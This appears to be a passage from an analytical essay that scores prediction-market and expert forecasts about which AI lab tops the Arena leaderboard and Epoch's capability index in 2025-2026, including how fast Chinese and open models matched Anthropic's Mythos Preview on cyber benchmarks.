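Ties are common because Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically. Contracts have treated ties differently, so the same tie could end a lead under one contract but not another. Kalshi's 2024 rules settled a tie as No, according to Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* Under the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, Polymarket in 2025 resolved a tie for first place in favor of the company that came first alphabetically. In another 2025 contract, listed by Polymarket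 Explorer, traders bet on whether xAI would stay in first place without a break from 18 February to 31 March, and a tie did not count against xAI.

### Did the favourite win?

Google won Polymarket's contest every month from August 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October. A forecaster who always named the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months. The same rule does much worse further ahead:

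| Months ahead | Same company first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| 2 | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| 3 | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 of 9 | 22% |

Only two changes of company caused all the failures in this table, so the 22% is not a reliable estimate. It mostly reflects that Google's run happened to last six months and Anthropic's eight.

The next table gives five dated market prices with known results. The last column shows the chance that the leader would keep first place throughout if the lead changed at a constant rate of twice in 14 months.

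| Date of price | Contest | Favourite | Winner | Constant-rate chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | end of 2025 | Google, 47% | Google | not calculated |
| Late 2025 | end of March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 65% |
| Late 2025 | end of June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 42% |
| 12 January 2026 | end of March 2026 | Google, 79% | Anthropic | 69% |
| 11 June 2026 | end of June 2026 | Anthropic, 85% | Anthropic | 91% |

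The May 2025 price is from Manifold, where people bet with play money. The late-2025 prices are from The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, and the June price is from Polymarket Explorer.

The favourite won in two of the five cases. In the other three, traders made the same mistake: they expected Google to stay ahead, but Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, took first place on Arena in February. The Deep View attributed the high market prices for Google to its momentum from a very good 2025.

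In all four Polymarket cases the favourite was the company that had won the latest monthly contest. The simple rule would have made the same four picks, so the market could only have added something through better probabilities. It did not do so in January. The Brier score measures this by adding up the squared errors over all outcomes, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible. Traders had Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic, the eventual winner, at 3.6%:

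0.79² + 0.103² + 0.055² + (1 − 0.036)² = 1.57

Giving each of the four companies 25% would have scored 0.75. That comparison is a little harsh, since one surprise will make any confident forecast score badly. The constant-rate figures also benefit from using changes that nobody could have known about in January.

Five prices are far too few to give a general success rate, and only one was recorded less than two months before the contest ended. A proper test would compare the price on the first day of every month with the result. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* lists 7,380 traders for the June 2026 contest, which should be enough to make the prices meaningful. But trading has fallen from $36 million on Polymarket's December 2025 contest to $4 million in October 2026.

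Another problem for Kalshi's traders is that they bet on named models, and Kalshi doesn't list every model that might win. No listed model won in July, September or October 2026, so the favourite lost in all three months regardless of its price.

### The best model according to whom?

The markets forecast which company will top a leaderboard, and that company is often not the one leading ECI. OpenAI led ECI at the end of 11 of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026, assuming that GPT-6 Astra still led in October, but it won none of Polymarket's contests in that time. The two rankings had the same company in first place at the end of only four of those months (November 2025 and June, July and August 2026).

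OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took a clear lead on Epoch's ECI. One trader had paid an average of 52 cents for OpenAI in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, but Google won. Anyone who bought OpenAI because they expected GPT-5 to be the most capable model lost the bet, even though they were right by Epoch's measure.

A model can also stay at the top of Arena long after its developer has built a better one. Claude Opus 4.6 won Kalshi's contest every month from February to June 2026, counting its ordinary and "thinking" versions as one model. By 30 June it was 145 days old, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed it on ECI.

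Two markets on "the top AI model" for December 2025 could have resolved to different winners on the same day, depending on whether they used leaderboard scores corrected for style. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* lists a separate contest on the same leaderboard with style control on.

On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the best model at the end of the month. Google had the top three models on Arena: Gemini 4 Carbon (1,539 points), Argon (1,528) and Neon (1,523). With six days left, the constant-rate rule gives 97.2%, almost the same as the market price. The top two models on ECI, however, were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The 97% was probably a good forecast of which lab would lead Arena, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which lab had the most capable model.

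### Forecasts about China

Prediction-market traders gave Chinese labs little chance of ranking first in 2025. On 3 January, according to Mousterou (2025), they gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of being first at the end of the month, and everything outside the five best-known American model families a 2% chance. In May, Manifold's users gave Alibaba's Qwen a 1.8% chance of being first at the end of the year, when Google ranked first.

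In December 2024 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, predicted that China would start to lead the AI race in 2025 because it was leading in open models. He was right about open models, but on ECI the best Chinese model ended 2025 eight or nine months behind the American frontier. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was more accurate. It placed the leading Chinese lab about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026, and CAISI found the same gap for GLM-5.2's overall capabilities that June.

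Market prices for Chinese labs in 2026 look more optimistic, but they are close to worthless. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* showed these prices on 16 May:

| Company | Price | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 15% | $1,157 |
| Z.ai | 11% | $82 |
| DeepSeek | 10% | $440 |
| Alibaba | 9% | $0 |
| Moonshot | 9% | $320 |
| Baidu | 9% | $102 |
| Meituan | 7% | $1,183 |

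If the seven outcomes were independent, these prices would imply a 52% chance that at least one Chinese company would reach first place. Nobody had traded Alibaba's contract, so its 9% price presumably came from unfilled offers rather than anyone's considered estimate. Reporting it as the market's forecast would be misleading.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and RAND's, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, ask people for probabilities or dates instead of having them trade. They may well be better than markets at questions that attract little money, such as how long capability leads last. Market results alone can't show whether they are, and testing it would require a set of resolved panel questions that each specified a ranking and a date.

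### Did open models catch Mythos Preview on time?

*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 4 June 2026) reported a forecast by Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. It also reported that open models were expected to match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber within months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so with a lag of five to seven months, an equally good open model would appear between 7 September and 7 November.

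The estimate was a good description of the gap in June. AISI's own study a month later found lags of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI found a similar lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

As a forecast about Mythos Preview, it did less well, and the verdict depends on the test:

- **Building exploits.** Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close on time. Its 54% on ExploitBench is just below the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but Z.ai ran its own test.
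- **Epoch's Cyber-ECI.** GLM-5.3 probably fell short. Counted from the model's launch in August, the lag that Barry reports reaches back to before Mythos Preview. Counted from the publication of the result on 16 October, the range would include 7 April, and the forecast would look right.
- **AISI's range The Last Ones.** Kimi K3 clearly missed, because it finished far less often than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would have to run the same test before anyone could settle the question.

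Lambert is more definite. In the autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that the model had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". If he is right, Strait's forecast was correct. But GLM-5.3 probably had not crossed the threshold on the Cyber-ECI, and Lambert says he is not a cyber expert.

Open models most likely matched some of Mythos Preview's capabilities on schedule and the rest late. A forecaster who applied the usual lag to an unusually large jump in capability should have expected roughly this result.

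"Five to seven months behind" meant that open models would match April's closed frontier by November, not that the gap would close. The closed frontier had moved a long way by then, and AISI called the advance in cyber capability since April rapid. The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Most people could not use Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic had an internal version before that, so an open model that matched it in October would have been more than six months behind what Anthropic had built.

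### Other dated predictions

Insiders have underestimated the leading American labs at least twice. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than the six to 18 months Anthropic had expected. AISI thought no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Two did, although a setup error had made the range easier. Both organizations knew these tests and models better than almost anyone, so inside knowledge doesn't seem to prevent this error.

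A later forecast from Anthropic is much harder to score. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the company expected many others to develop "Mythos-class" models within six to 12 months, but it is unclear how many companies would count as "many". OpenAI certainly counts as one of them. The Japanese company Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra system matches Mythos Preview in engineering, science and reasoning, and the founder of China's 360 Security Technology called his company's Tulongfeng system "China's version of Mythos". Anyone who accepts such claims could already call the forecast correct, but confirming them with an independent cyber test for each company would mean waiting.

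One good result can also lead people to conclude too early that a lead has closed. The security company Semgrep tested models on finding places where an application fails to check whether a user may see a requested record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model 37%, on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. Semgrep called its post "We have Mythos at home", but the two-point win was very little evidence about the overall lead. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working exploit, the ability that had made Mythos important.

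Lambert's own forecast is too vague to check. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. After October's wave of critical vulnerabilities, he still largely stands by the claim but admits that he should have specified what "fine" meant. His opponents' warnings of "disaster" and "chaos" are also too vague to check.

scaling01's projection that a Chinese model will reach 161 on ECI in March 2027 is better specified, and it is still open.
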